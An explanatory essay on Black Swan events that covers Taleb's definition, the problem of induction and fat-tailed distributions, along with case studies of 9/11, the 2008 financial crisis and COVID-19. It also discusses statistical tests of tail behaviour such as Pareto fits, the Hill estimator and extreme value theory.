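# Black Swan events: rare, high-impact surprises and feedback in social systems

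## What a Black Swan is

A Black Swan is an event that its observers did not expect, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a derivatives trader who became an essayist and a professor of risk engineering, gave the term this meaning in *The Black Swan* (2007). His examples include the outbreak of the First World War, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the Internet. The book sold over three million copies, according to the University of St Andrews's page on the *Prologue to The Black Swan*. In everyday speech, the phrase now refers to almost any nasty surprise. This use mixes up several claims that need different evidence.

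### From a Latin joke to the problem of induction

The phrase is much older than the book. About nineteen centuries ago, the Roman satirist Juvenal described a good wife as a rare bird, very like a black swan. The joke worked because Romans assumed black swans did not exist. The Conversation's *A rare bird* recounts how versions of the phrase spread through several European languages as a stock term for the impossible, like flying pigs.

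Dutch sailors were probably the first Europeans to see black swans. In 1636 Antonie Caen noted black birds "as large as swans" off Bernier Island, on the west coast of Australia. The famous sighting came in 1697, when Willem de Vlamingh charted part of the coast. On 10 January, according to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Swartle swaane drift op het eyland Rottnest*, his expedition became the first to venture up what is now the Swan River, named after the black swans there. The sailors caught three and took them to Batavia (now Jakarta), where the birds died. The news spread slowly. In 1792 a French botanist recorded black swans in Tasmania, apparently unaware that Europeans already knew of them. The Noongar people, who live around the Swan River, had known of the birds long before the Dutch arrived, and had a story in which an eagle tears out a boastful swan's white feathers.

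The black swan became philosophers' standard illustration of the problem of induction, which is how to justify inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume posed the problem in 1739 and restated it more briefly in 1748, using bread as his example. People expect the next loaf to nourish them because every loaf so far has. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic cannot prove that assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. Hume concluded that people make the inference out of habit, not reasoning. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered him.

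According to Australian Geographic's *Black swan*, John Stuart Mill used "all swans are white" in 1843 to show how a long run of consistent observations can support a false conclusion. Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, argued that no number of white swans justifies the general statement. Retreating to "probably all swans are white" does not help, because that weaker claim needs its own principle of induction. Popper's alternative was to deduce predictions from a theory and look for one that fails. A theory that passes such tests is merely unrefuted, and one black swan is enough to refute the theory that all swans are white.

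Taleb starts from this asymmetry but addresses a different problem. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to the book's second edition, he distinguishes the logical problem, which concerns the possibility of an exception, from his own, which concerns the role of exceptional events in history and in people's lives. Hume's doubt applies equally to bread, swans and bank shares, but the logical problem leaves out the difference in stakes. A few ornithologists lost a theory when they were wrong about swans, whereas being wrong about bank shares can bring down a country's banking system.

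### The three attributes and the turkey

Taleb's 2007 definition of a Black Swan has three parts, which he summarizes as "rarity, extreme impact, and retrospective (though not prospective) predictability". The event is an outlier, meaning that nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, and it has an extreme impact. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. This third part describes people rather than the event, and psychologists call the tendency hindsight bias. A footnote adds that the failure of a highly expected event to occur also counts as a Black Swan.

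The idea grew out of Taleb's earlier book, *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), which was mainly about traders who mistake luck for skill. If a bet wins a little 99 times in 100 and otherwise takes everything the bettor owns, a trader who makes it fifty times has about a 60 percent chance of never losing. A trader with that record will probably credit talent. In *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, Taleb (2004) called such errors the soft problem of randomness, because statisticians know how to correct them by counting the ruined traders along with the survivors. The hard problem is that nobody observes probabilities directly. The odds are known in this example, but real traders have only the record, and a record without a disaster fits a safe trade and a ruinous one about equally well. Taleb had already discussed black swans in finance in the 2001 book, and in *The Black Swan* (2007) he extended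 the hard problem to history, science and technology.

Taleb's best-known illustration of a Black Swan is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for a thousand days. Each feeding gives the turkey more evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001, shortly before Thanksgiving, the farmer kills it. HedgeNordic's *The Thanksgiving turkey-black swan dilemma* (2015) quotes Taleb's 2007 wording, in which the bird "will incur a revision of belief".

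Suppose the turkey estimates its chances with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of another feeding after *n* feedings in a row as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). On the first morning the probability is one half. After a thousand feedings it is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 percent, so the turkey is most confident on the day it dies. The rule applies only if every day is a draw from the same process, and the farmer's plan makes that false. More feedings would only have strengthened the error, but checking a calendar or learning what happened to last year's turkeys would have helped a great deal.

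Bankers have reasoned in the same way. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) mentions a friend who borrowed money to buy a package of subprime loans because the trade had looked safe over thirty years of history. But the rarer an event is, the longer the record needed to estimate its frequency. Taleb roughly estimates that this takes about 3,000 days of data for an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens once in 5,000.

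Black Swans can be beneficial as well as harmful. Taleb counts most important discoveries and technologies among them, and in the prologue he advises being robust to the bad ones and exposed to the good ones. A person's exposure depends on how the possible gains compare with the possible losses. A lender earns at most the agreed interest and can lose the whole loan, so a large surprise is nearly always harmful. An investor in new companies can lose only the stake and may gain hundreds of times as much. Laboratory research is similar, since a failed experiment costs a known sum and a lucky one may create a new industry. Barth and Schreft (2025) point out in *Black Swans and Financial Stability* that public discussion focuses heavily on the catastrophes.

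### Risk, uncertainty and the shape of a distribution

Economics has an older name for the turkey's problem, Knightian uncertainty. In 1921 Frank Knight separated risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix, the chance of drawing red is one in three, which is a risk. The chance of drawing yellow is uncertain, because it could be anywhere from zero to two in three. A deeper kind of uncertainty is possible when the list of outcomes is itself wrong, as when someone reaches into the urn and pulls out a door key.

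In a Federal Reserve working paper, the economists Barth and Schreft reserve "black swan" for an event that nobody had conceived of as possible. They use "grey swan" for an event that people know can happen but cannot assign a probability. Taleb's *Glossary* to the 2007 book defines a grey swan slightly differently, as a rare event that people can partly take into account and roughly model, but not calculate precisely, such as an earthquake or a stock market crash. Taleb also defines a Black Swan relative to a particular observer, so an event can be a Black Swan for someone who never looked at the odds even if others had measured them quite well. A Black Swan therefore does not require Knightian uncertainty for everybody.

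Even when people know what can happen, much depends on how large the largest cases are. A probability distribution describes how likely each possible value of a quantity is, and its tails cover the extreme values. Height has a thin tail. If a thousand adults average 1.7 metres, their heights add up to 1,700 metres, and adding a 2.5-metre giant raises the total by about 0.15 percent. Wealth has a fat tail. If a thousand people have $100,000 each, their wealth adds up to $100 million, and adding one person with $100 billion raises the total about a thousandfold. Extreme values hardly affect the total and average of a thin-tailed quantity, but they can dominate both when the tail is fat.

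Taleb makes the same comparison with body weight and Bill Gates's fortune, and calls the two kinds of territory Mediocristan and Extremistan. Physical limits explain part of the difference. Human height has a physical limit, but prices do not, as the German hyperinflation of the 1920s showed. Taleb accepts that ordinary statistics works very well in Mediocristan but objects to using it in Extremistan, so his doubt is narrower than Popper's. One of his charts follows a portfolio of derivatives tied to British interest rates from 1988 to 2008. Close to 99 percent of its variation over those twenty years occurred on a single day, when the European Monetary System broke down. An analyst whose data stopped the day before would have thought the portfolio was stable.

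Feedback is a process whose output affects its own input. Negative feedback dampens a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off because the room has warmed up. Positive feedback amplifies a change. Taleb's example is people buying a book because other people bought it, so that a small early lead can turn the book into a bestseller. A bank run works the same way, since each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. Expectations can also be part of the loop. George Soros uses the word "reflexivity" for the two-way influence between a situation and what people think of it. Taleb argues that the attacks of September 11, 2001 succeeded partly because hardly anyone expected them, and that airlines would have locked their cockpit doors if officials had taken the possibility seriously.

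### Surprise, fat tails and feedback are separate claims

Someone who calls a market crash a Black Swan may mean that it surprised people, that market losses have a fat tail, or that panic caused more panic. Often they mean all three. Each claim can be true without the others, but they tend to occur together. Positive feedback can turn small disturbances into very large ones, which fattens the tail. A fat tail in turn leads to surprise, because most stretches of the record contain no extreme case and look calm.

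The turkey's death was a surprise, but turkey lifespans have a thin tail because farmers slaughter the birds at about the same age. The turkey's trust in the farmer also did not hasten its slaughter.

A fat tail can occur without feedback or surprise. One example is a lamp that spins in front of a very long straight wall and flashes at random moments. Most flashes land nearby, but occasionally the beam is almost parallel to the wall and lands so far away that one flash outweighs thousands of others in the average distance. No flash influences the next, and anyone who knows a little trigonometry would expect some to land very far away.

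Feedback without surprise or high impact is ordinary. A thermostat uses feedback to keep the temperature within a narrow band. Even positive feedback can be unremarkable. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls, but every sound technician expects this, and the amplifier's power limits how loud it gets.

Barth and Schreft argue that tail events and black swans are logically distinct. In their view, calling something a tail event places it in a known distribution, so its likelihood must be well understood, whereas a black swan shows that the accepted model was wrong. The distinction is right, but the likelihood of a tail event need not be well understood. People can know that a quantity has a fat tail and still have little idea how likely its worst values are, because those values are missing from the record. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his 2011 testimony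 to the US Congress, Taleb used this point to argue against a government plan to measure financial risk centrally. He said that rarer events have larger consequences and probabilities that are harder to compute.

Distinguishing surprise, fat tails and feedback matters because their remedies differ. If surprise was the only problem, the observers may have just needed better information, as the turkey did. If the distribution has a fat tail, people need to limit how much they can lose, however good their information is. If feedback caused the damage, it may be possible to interrupt the loop, for instance by insuring bank deposits so that depositors have no reason to run.

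### Questions for judging a Black Swan claim

Assessing a claim that something was or will be a Black Swan means answering five questions. The order matters because a vague answer to an early question makes the later answers unreliable.

1. Whom did the event surprise, how large was its impact, and what had those people written down or staked money on beforehand? Explanations that appeared only afterwards are poor evidence of what anyone could have foreseen.
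2. Do a few extreme cases dominate the quantity at stake, be it deaths, losses or sales? Answering this takes data on many events, not only the famous one.
3. Did people's reactions to one another produce or enlarge the event, or did a shock from outside do most of the work?
4. What is a forecast worth here? A good record on ordinary questions may say little about the extremes, and a probability without a size leaves out how bad the outcome could be.
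5. If no probability deserves trust, which course of action is still tolerable when the estimates turn out badly wrong, and does it avoid a loss from which there is no recovery?

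## Deciding whether an event was a Black Swan

Knowing how an event turned out changes what people remember about their earlier expectations. To judge whether the event surprised them, it is therefore safer to rely on evidence from before the event than to ask them afterward. Later explanations are best left until last.

### Starting before the event

Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome systematically overestimate how well they could have foreseen it, a tendency called hindsight bias (Vermeulen, 2025, *The black swan paradox*). An analyst who gave a housing crash a 5 percent chance in 2006 may sincerely remember in 2009 having thought it fairly likely. Taleb complained in 2004 that the bias keeps people from learning from the past, because they remember events as less random than they were.

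Self-interest can push the other way. Officials who ignored a warning have a reason to claim that nobody could have known, and Vermeulen, a psychologist, points out that calling an event a Black Swan can absolve them of responsibility. A procedure that guards against both distortions has five steps:

1. Define the event. "COVID-19" can mean the appearance of a new virus in one city or the worldwide deaths and economic damage that followed.
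2. Name the observer, such as a health ministry, a bank's directors or the passengers on a plane.
3. Fix a date before the event.
4. Collect what that observer had written, read or staked money on by that date, including warnings about things that never happened.
5. Only then measure the impact and read the later explanations.

The false alarms matter because someone warned of almost every disaster before it happened. A person who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right, so it is more useful to ask whether the warning stood out from the others at the time.

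Starting from disasters and looking back for warnings also creates a bias in the opposite direction. It finds mostly the warnings that failed, because when people act on a warning in time, there is no disaster to study. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors by 10 September 2001. The 11 September attacks never happen, pilots dislike the doors, and voters may well remove the legislator from office for wasting money.

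The procedure also needs a standard for what counts as expecting an event. A workable one is whether observers knew enough to justify acting differently. They need not have known the date and place, since engineers design buildings to withstand earthquakes that nobody can forecast that precisely. A mention in a thriller, however, is not enough by itself. The answer can also depend on the decision being made. A bank deciding how much capital to hold can use a warning with no date, but a speculator betting on a crash within the year cannot.

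### Three events and what people knew

For the attacks of 11 September 2001, the natural cut-off is the day before. Vermeulen has collected much of what people knew by then. Terrorists had already attacked the World Trade Center in 1993, and there had been hundreds of hijackings. In 1994 hijackers seized Flight 8969, an Air France flight from Algeria, before French commandos stopped them. According to the French prime minister, they intended to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor*, published the same year, a man flies a Boeing 747 into the US Capitol. In 2000, Uzbek spies told French intelligence that Osama bin Laden was planning to hijack planes in the United States, though *Le Monde* only revealed that report in 2007.

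Whether the attacks were a Black Swan depends on who knew what beforehand. The French report was secret, so nobody working in the towers could have read it. The attacks were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the hijackers, who had planned them. The answer is less clear for American aviation officials. They knew about the 1993 attack and about hijackings, but hundreds of hijackings had ended without a plane hitting a building. Vermeulen concludes that the attacks were imaginable but that their probability was difficult to predict. Statisticians have since estimated how likely an attack that deadly was, but their estimates don't show what officials expected at the time.

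Officials did not need to predict the day or the target, though, since a locked cockpit door works against any hijacker. For them, the attacks were therefore probably closer to a grey swan, a known possibility to which they gave too little weight. Confirming this would require examining the files those officials read, including all the threats that came to nothing.

People disagreed from the start about whether the financial crisis was a Black Swan. In 2008 Taleb described the banks as having bet against Black Swans and lost more than a trillion dollars. Others thought the crisis was foreseeable and had been mislabelled. Mother Jones (2009) called it "hardly unprecedented" and quoted a reader's comment that lots of people foresee that a bubble will burst but not when. INSEAD's *Dirty White Swans* (2010), a business school briefing, took the same view of most supposed Black Swans, arguing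 that they surprise people because people dismiss obvious evidence, rely on what they have seen in their own lifetimes, and decline to insure against risks they have already identified.

The point about lifetimes fits the housing market well. An American banker in 2005 could easily recall recent house prices at home, but would have had to look further back in history or abroad, for example to Japan, to see how badly a housing market can fall. Warnings also had a poor reputation because the people who issued them had been wrong for years.

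Whether the 2008 financial crisis was a Black Swan depends partly on which event is meant. A fall in American house prices was foreseeable, and some people foresaw it. The near-collapse of the banking system was harder to foresee, because how much a given fall would damage one bank depended on mistakes that other banks had made. For a risk manager who trusted a model fitted to recent data, the collapse was a Black Swan. It can hardly have been one for Taleb, who had criticized banks' risk models since the 1990s. Regulators had less excuse than the risk manager, since they could have required larger down payments without knowing when prices would fall. Doing so in 2005 would have made a regulator look like an enemy of home ownership, which helps explain why regulators held back, but they could still have imagined the danger.

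Whether COVID-19 was a Black Swan depends almost entirely on how one defines the event. The appearance of a dangerous new virus did not surprise health authorities. The World Health Organization had issued tens of outbreak alerts per month for 25 years, and a related virus had caused the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003.

The worldwide consequences were harder to foresee. Vermeulen notes that none of those alerts had led to anything as deadly, fast and disruptive as COVID-19. SARS had stayed largely within China, and no pandemic had killed a million people so quickly since the Hong Kong flu of the late 1960s. An official who had read hundreds of alerts that had little consequence had some excuse for expecting another SARS.

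A global pandemic was clearly a known possibility before COVID-19. Everyone in public health knew about the 1918 influenza pandemic. De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying the Unexpected* that several studies and Taleb's own 2007 book had described the spread of a new virus as a possibility. Judged by what each knew in November 2019, COVID-19 was a grey swan for a health ministry but a Black Swan for a restaurant owner who had never thought about pandemics.

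### When "it was predictable" counts both ways

Taleb rejected the Black Swan label for COVID-19 because, he said, the pandemic was "wholly predictable". Vermeulen objects that this reasoning is circular. Taleb's third attribute of a Black Swan is that people call it predictable after it has happened. Calling an event predictable can therefore count either for or against the label, which Vermeulen compares to "heads I win, tails you lose". He also likens it to the paradox of the barber who shaves only those who never shave themselves.

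The barber comparison goes too far. The rule about the barber contradicts itself, whereas "predictable" has two meanings here. An event may be predictable from the evidence available beforehand, or it may only seem predictable afterwards. Taleb's third attribute uses the second meaning and applies only to events that really were outliers. The argument is not circular if evidence dated before the event has already settled whether it was an outlier. Vermeulen partly accepts this, since he allows that solid predictions made before an event would settle the matter, but he objects that they are often missing.

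Without evidence dated before the event, the hindsight objection holds, and it applies to Taleb's claim too. He said in 2020 that the pandemic had been predictable, which is what hindsight bias would produce.

In late January 2020, Taleb, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam published a short note on the systemic risk from the coronavirus. Vermeulen is unimpressed because the note came almost two months after the first reported case. He compares it to tracking a tsunami through binoculars a few minutes after the earthquake. In the note, the three also expressed doubts about whether China's containment measures would work, so Vermeulen thinks even they had not fully anticipated what followed.

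Whether the note counts again depends on which event is meant. It came too late to predict the outbreak, but most of the worldwide damage still lay ahead in January, so places far from the outbreak could still use a warning. As late as 24 February, President Trump was saying that the virus was under control. The note is therefore fair evidence that governments could have seen a global spread coming some weeks in advance. Taleb's later quarrel over the value of COVID-19 forecasts is a separate matter. The note does not show that the pandemic was "wholly predictable" in 2019. The older studies and the 2007 book are better evidence for that period, and they establish only that such a pandemic was possible.

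Vermeulen also uses Taleb's prologue against him. Taleb wrote there that the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would not have done the damage it did if people had expected it. COVID-19 did enormous damage, so by the same reasoning nobody had expected it. The reasoning is bad in both cases because it assumes that people act on what they expect. Many people knowingly live on flood plains, for example. Severe damage is evidence of missing or inadequate precautions, which can have many causes besides surprise.

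### What historians object to

Historians have noticed another weakness in Taleb's third attribute. He writes that people "concoct" explanations after a Black Swan, which make it "explainable and predictable", as if being able to explain an event meant it could have been predicted. Bennett (2014), in *The Black Swan and the owl of Minerva*, argues that this is often not the case. An explanation can be sound and still have been useless for prediction, because the event itself reveals information that nobody had before.

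One of his examples is the destruction of Air Botswana's fleet on 11 October 1999 by one of its own pilots, Captain Chris Phatswe. The airline could not have predicted it, but afterwards anyone could attribute it to Phatswe's decision and, presumably, poor security. The earthquake that struck Christchurch, New Zealand, on 22 February 2011 was well outside the range people had considered plausible there, yet tectonic stress is a sound explanation for it.

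Bennett says historians usually treat a cause as something that makes an outcome more probable but not certain. If history ran again from 1996, the September 11 hijackers might have picked another target, or the authorities might have caught them. He adds that historians are among the scholars most sceptical of prediction, so Taleb was criticising his natural allies.

Taleb replies that convincing stories are easy to come up with. If Hannibal had defeated Rome, historians would have explained his victory just as convincingly from the same background. Gene Callahan, one of Taleb's critics, answered that Rome's ability to keep its allies is a good explanation of Hannibal's defeat. As a determinist, Callahan also denies that Hannibal could have won in those circumstances. Bennett observes that each man starts from an assertion he cannot prove.

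Deciding whether an event was a Black Swan does not require settling that argument. Even the best explanation of Hannibal's defeat does not show what the Romans expected before the war. People also explain events that everyone expected, such as a favourite's election victory, so the existence of explanations cannot distinguish Black Swans from other important events.

### A surprise for whom?

Taleb defends the concept mainly by arguing that a Black Swan is relative to the observer. He wrote in a footnote to the prologue of the book's second edition (2010) that trying to define an "objective Black Swan" is the most severe mistake people make in interpreting the idea. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) calls observer dependence "a central property" and repeats his example of the turkey, whose Black Swan is a white swan for the butcher. Grey swans are also relative, since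 a crash that one analyst allowed for by using a fat-tailed distribution can be a Black Swan for a colleague who assumed a thin-tailed one.

Defining a Black Swan relative to an observer helps with the difficulty of classifying September 11, since French spies and New York office workers can reach different verdicts. But almost everything surprises somebody, so if people can choose the observer after the event, they can call any disaster a Black Swan, and the claim becomes unfalsifiable.

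Whether an event was a Black Swan depends on the observer, but naming the observer and the date in advance makes the claim testable. Suppose a bank's directors say that the collapse of the mortgage market was a Black Swan for them. A board paper from 2006 that discusses such a collapse would be strong evidence against their claim.

Taleb does not always follow his own rule. When he calls an event "wholly predictable", he does not say who could have predicted it. His prologue lists the market crash of 1987 among events with Black Swan dynamics, but elsewhere he gives a stock market crash as an example of a grey swan. Both descriptions could be right for different observers, but he would have to say who those observers are.

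Vermeulen goes further. He thinks judgements of rarity and impact depend so heavily on personality, ideology and experience that events belong on a continuum of perceived predictability and perceived impact. He even asks whether people should be free to report these judgements as they report feelings, which are neither true nor false. The continuum is sensible, since expectation comes in degrees, but hindsight bias already affects the perceptions researchers gather after an event. He also asks who has the authority to decide what was predictable. Epidemiologists are the right people to say what their field knew in 2019, but an inquiry can use documents to find out what a particular minister knew, without special training in viruses.

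Someone can be surprised by an event and still be at fault for not foreseeing it. In *Recognizing When Black Swans Aren't*, an essay for the Society of Actuaries, Werther (2013) argues that risk managers apply the Black Swan label to many rare events they could have foreseen with broader knowledge and a better mix of methods. He reserves the term "true" Black Swan for events that current methods cannot predict. As evidence that foresight is a real skill, he cites stock analysts who have been named "Best on the Street" six, seven or eight times. This is weak support, because a few among thousands of analysts will win repeatedly by luck, and choosing good shares is a different task from foreseeing a banking collapse.

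His distinction is still useful for assigning blame. Once we know that an observer was surprised, we can ask how much effort it would have taken to learn of the risk. Bankers in 2005 could have started with little effort by looking at Japanese house prices.

### Measuring surprise from past sizes

De Marzo and colleagues try to replace these judgements with a number. They rank past events by size and check how the largest ones compare. In some records the biggest event towers over the second, which towers over the third, and nothing in the data points to an upper limit. In others the top few events are all about the same size, as if something were holding them down. A parameter called *Q* captures the difference. It is near zero when the data give no hint of a limit and large when they do. A second parameter, γ, describes how steeply sizes fall from one rank to the next. Together they give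 an estimate of the ceiling:

ceiling = old record × ((*Q* + 1) / *Q*)^γ

As *Q* approaches zero the ceiling goes to infinity, and as *Q* grows the ceiling closes in on the old record. The "Blackness" β of a new event is then:

β = (new size − old record) / (ceiling − old record)

A value below 0 means the event has not broken the record and is a white swan. A value between 0 and 1 means it has broken the record but stayed under the ceiling, so it is a grey swan. A value above 1 means it has exceeded the ceiling and is a black swan.

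The blackest event examined was the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 on 3 March 1974. It killed 346 people, about twice as many as any earlier air accident. Earlier data had suggested a ceiling of about 200 deaths. With round figures of 175 for the old record and 200 for the ceiling, an accident that killed 190 people would score 0.6, while Flight 981 would score about 6.8. The ceiling had risen because airlines had introduced wide-body aircraft, which carry roughly twice as many passengers, in the late 1960s.

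Of the ten events that De Marzo and colleagues scored, three others were black. They were the First World War, the September 11 attacks and Lionel Messi's 455 goals in the Spanish football league. The Second World War and the 1987 crash were grey. The same method gives the size that a future event would have to exceed:

| Quantity | Threshold for a Black Swan |
|---|---|
| Deaths in a pandemic | 5.8 billion |
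| Area burned by a wildfire in Alberta | 1.55 million hectares, about one and a half times the record |
| Magnitude of an Italian earthquake | 7.46, against a record of 7.32 |
| Deaths in a war between states | None, however large the war |
| Daily change in the Dow Jones index | None, however large the change |

These results are odd. Messi's goals qualify as a Black Swan although they changed little outside football, while a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not, because the data include only 35 pandemics and so barely limit the estimate of how large one could be.

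β also depends on what the observer knows, since it measures surprise for someone who knows only the sizes of past events. Anyone who had counted the seats on a wide-body jet knew that one crash could kill more than 300 people. De Marzo and colleagues themselves recommend studying a system's surroundings, because changes there can sometimes reveal in advance that the maximum possible event size is about to jump. Taleb goes further in his 2020 book and says that an objective probabilistic model of Black Swans "defeats the purpose". That seems right for the label as a whole, but β has some value as a check on one narrow kind of surprise, because it does not count every record-breaking event as a Black Swan.

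### The version of the test that survives

A defensible test is narrower than Taleb's definition. An event was a Black Swan for a named observer if, on a stated date beforehand, that observer gave nothing like it any weight in their decisions, and if its impact on them was extreme by a measure that does not depend on how surprised they were. The test leaves out the explanations people give afterward. People usually come up with these after a Black Swan, which is a reason to distrust anyone's memory of it.

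An advantage of this test is that someone applying it can be wrong. However, they may be unable to reach an answer when there is no evidence. Observers who wrote nothing about a risk may never have thought of it, or they may have found it too obvious or too embarrassing to write down. Financial decisions are often better evidence. An insurer that excluded pandemics from its policies in 2018 had certainly thought about them, regardless of what its executives remember now.

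## Testing whether a few extreme cases dominate

Statisticians have methods for testing whether a few extreme cases make up most of a total. Unlike surprise, which depends on the observer, this is a property of the quantity itself. But the methods need data on very large events, and even a long record contains few of them.

### The Pareto tail

In the 1890s the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto found that the number of people with incomes above a given level falls as a power of that level. Tails of this shape now carry his name. If a Pareto tail begins at size *m*, then for any larger size *x*:

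P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

The exceedance probability, the chance that a case is larger than *x*, is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. Doubling *x* multiplies this probability by 2^(−α), whatever the starting value of *x*, and for α = 1.5 that factor is about 0.35. If insurance losses have such a tail, about 35 percent of the losses above $1 million are also above $2 million, and about 35 percent of those above $1 billion are also above $2 billion.

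A bell curve thins out much faster than a Pareto tail. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean. In a bell curve, fewer than one in a million of the values more than 3 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 6 above it. Under a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, about a third of the events that break a record more than double it. An analyst who wrongly assumes a bell curve will treat such an event as practically impossible.

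The exponent also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. Suppose we sort cases by size into bands from *m* to 2*m*, from 2*m* to 4*m*, and so on. From one band to the next, sizes double and the number of cases is multiplied by 2^(−α), so each band adds 2^(1−α) times as much to the total as the band below it. With α = 1.5 that factor is 0.71, so the contributions shrink and the mean is finite, at 3*m*. At α = 1 every band adds the same amount, and since there is no last band, the mean is infinite. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, depends on squared sizes. These quadruple from band to band, which at α = 2 offsets the fall in the number of cases, so the variance is already infinite there.

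| α | Share of cases beyond a threshold that are also beyond twice that threshold | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | Finite | Finite |
| 1.5 | 35% | Finite | Infinite |
| 0.7 | 62% | Infinite | Infinite |

The average of any list of numbers is finite, so nobody observes an infinite mean. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, explains that when α is below 1, the sample average keeps growing as more data come in. When α is between 1 and 2, the true mean is finite, but the sample average fluctuates widely around it.

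Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines a United States where heights follow a power law but still average 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who met them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and underestimate the average until they met a giant.

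Published exponents can't always be compared directly, because authors use different conventions. Many give the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1. Others give ξ (xi), which is 1/α and so rises as the tail gets fatter. The values of α below all follow the formula above.

### Mandelbrot's cotton prices

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, then at IBM, introduced Pareto tails to finance in his 1963 paper "The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices". Since Louis Bachelier's thesis of 1900, the standard model had assumed that price changes follow a bell curve. Mandelbrot tested this with cotton prices going back to the nineteenth century. He plotted how often price changes exceeded each size, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A Pareto tail makes a straight line on such a plot, and the cotton data came close to one for both daily and monthly changes. He put α at about 1.7.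 If that was right, the variance was infinite, and economists who measured the riskiness of cotton by its variance were trying to estimate a quantity with no finite value.

The exact value has not held up as a general rule for markets. In the late 1990s, physicists analyzed millions of stock price records and found an α of around 3, which still means a fat tail but gives a finite variance. They were studying stocks rather than cotton, but Mandelbrot also could not have found an α of 3, because the curves he fitted only allow values up to 2.

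Taleb dedicated *The Black Swan* to Mandelbrot. In a 2010 review excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, Garner and Ash see the book's central idea as an extension of Mandelbrot's work on markets to many other fields.

### Four checks, and how small samples spoil them

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies the usual checks to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19 as of April 2020. The average death toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. The paper concludes that the tail is so fat that the mean appears infinite. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) then showed that a different curve could have produced nearly all of the paper's evidence.

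Corral's alternative was the log-normal, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Its tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail, and its mean and variance are always finite. Over the range a real record covers, however, the log-normal and Pareto distributions can be almost impossible to tell apart.

On Mandelbrot's log-log plot, a Pareto tail appears as a straight line of slope −α. Cirillo and Taleb find that their epidemic data roughly follow such a line, but acknowledge that this is a necessary and not a sufficient condition for a Pareto tail. A log-normal distribution with a large spread bends so gradually that its upper part also looks straight.

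**The share of the largest case.** If the mean is finite, the largest case's share of the total shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Among the 72 epidemics it does not shrink. The Black Death, at 137.5 million deaths, accounts for 39 percent of all deaths on the list, and the three largest epidemics account for almost three quarters. Corral drew 72 random numbers from a log-normal distribution and arranged them so that the largest came eleventh, as the Black Death does in the historical order. The largest number's share followed nearly the same path as in the epidemic data, although a log-normal has a finite mean. The share is certain to shrink towards zero only with unlimited data, and it can shrink very slowly.

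The Hill estimator calculates α from the cases above a chosen threshold. It divides each case by the threshold, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes one over the result. If the threshold is 10 and the cases above it are 20, 50 and 100, the logarithms average 1.54, so α is 0.65. If we raise the threshold to 20, only two cases remain and α becomes 0.79. With a true Pareto tail, such differences are just noise. But in the epidemic data α climbs steadily as the threshold rises, as it would with a log-normal. Corral got 0.34 with a threshold of about 33,000 deaths, while Cirillo and Taleb's threshold of 200,000 gives 0.62.

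Only 25 epidemics lie above Cirillo and Taleb's threshold. The standard error they report implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7 for the tail exponent α. The mean is infinite if α is 1 or less, so the data alone don't show whether it is infinite. They concede in a footnote that more data might point to a finite mean.

**Extreme value theory.** This branch of statistics deals with maxima and with values beyond high thresholds. The Dutch have used it to decide how high to build their dykes. Its central result for this purpose is that, for a wide class of distributions, the amount *w* by which cases exceed a high enough threshold *u* approximately follows a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

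P(X − u > w, given X > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale. A positive ξ means a Pareto tail with α = 1/ξ, zero means a thinner, exponential tail, and a negative ξ means a hard upper limit. A big advantage of this method is that the analyst can ignore the shape of the distribution below the threshold. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the threshold must be. A low threshold includes ordinary cases that distort the fit, and a high one may leave too few cases to estimate the tail. For a log-normal distribution, the limiting value of ξ is 0, but a sample of 72 can easily give an estimate well above zero.

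Analysts often choose the threshold by plotting the average amount by which values above each possible threshold u exceed it. For a Pareto tail with a finite mean, this average is u/(α − 1), so it rises in proportion to the threshold. For an exponential tail, it stays flat. The average rises for the epidemics, but it also rises for Corral's simulated log-normal, which doesn't have a Pareto tail.

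Corral concluded that the data may be compatible with a Pareto tail but do not establish one. For the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 350,000 people, the Pareto and log-normal curves fit about equally well. When smaller epidemics are included, the log-normal fits significantly better.

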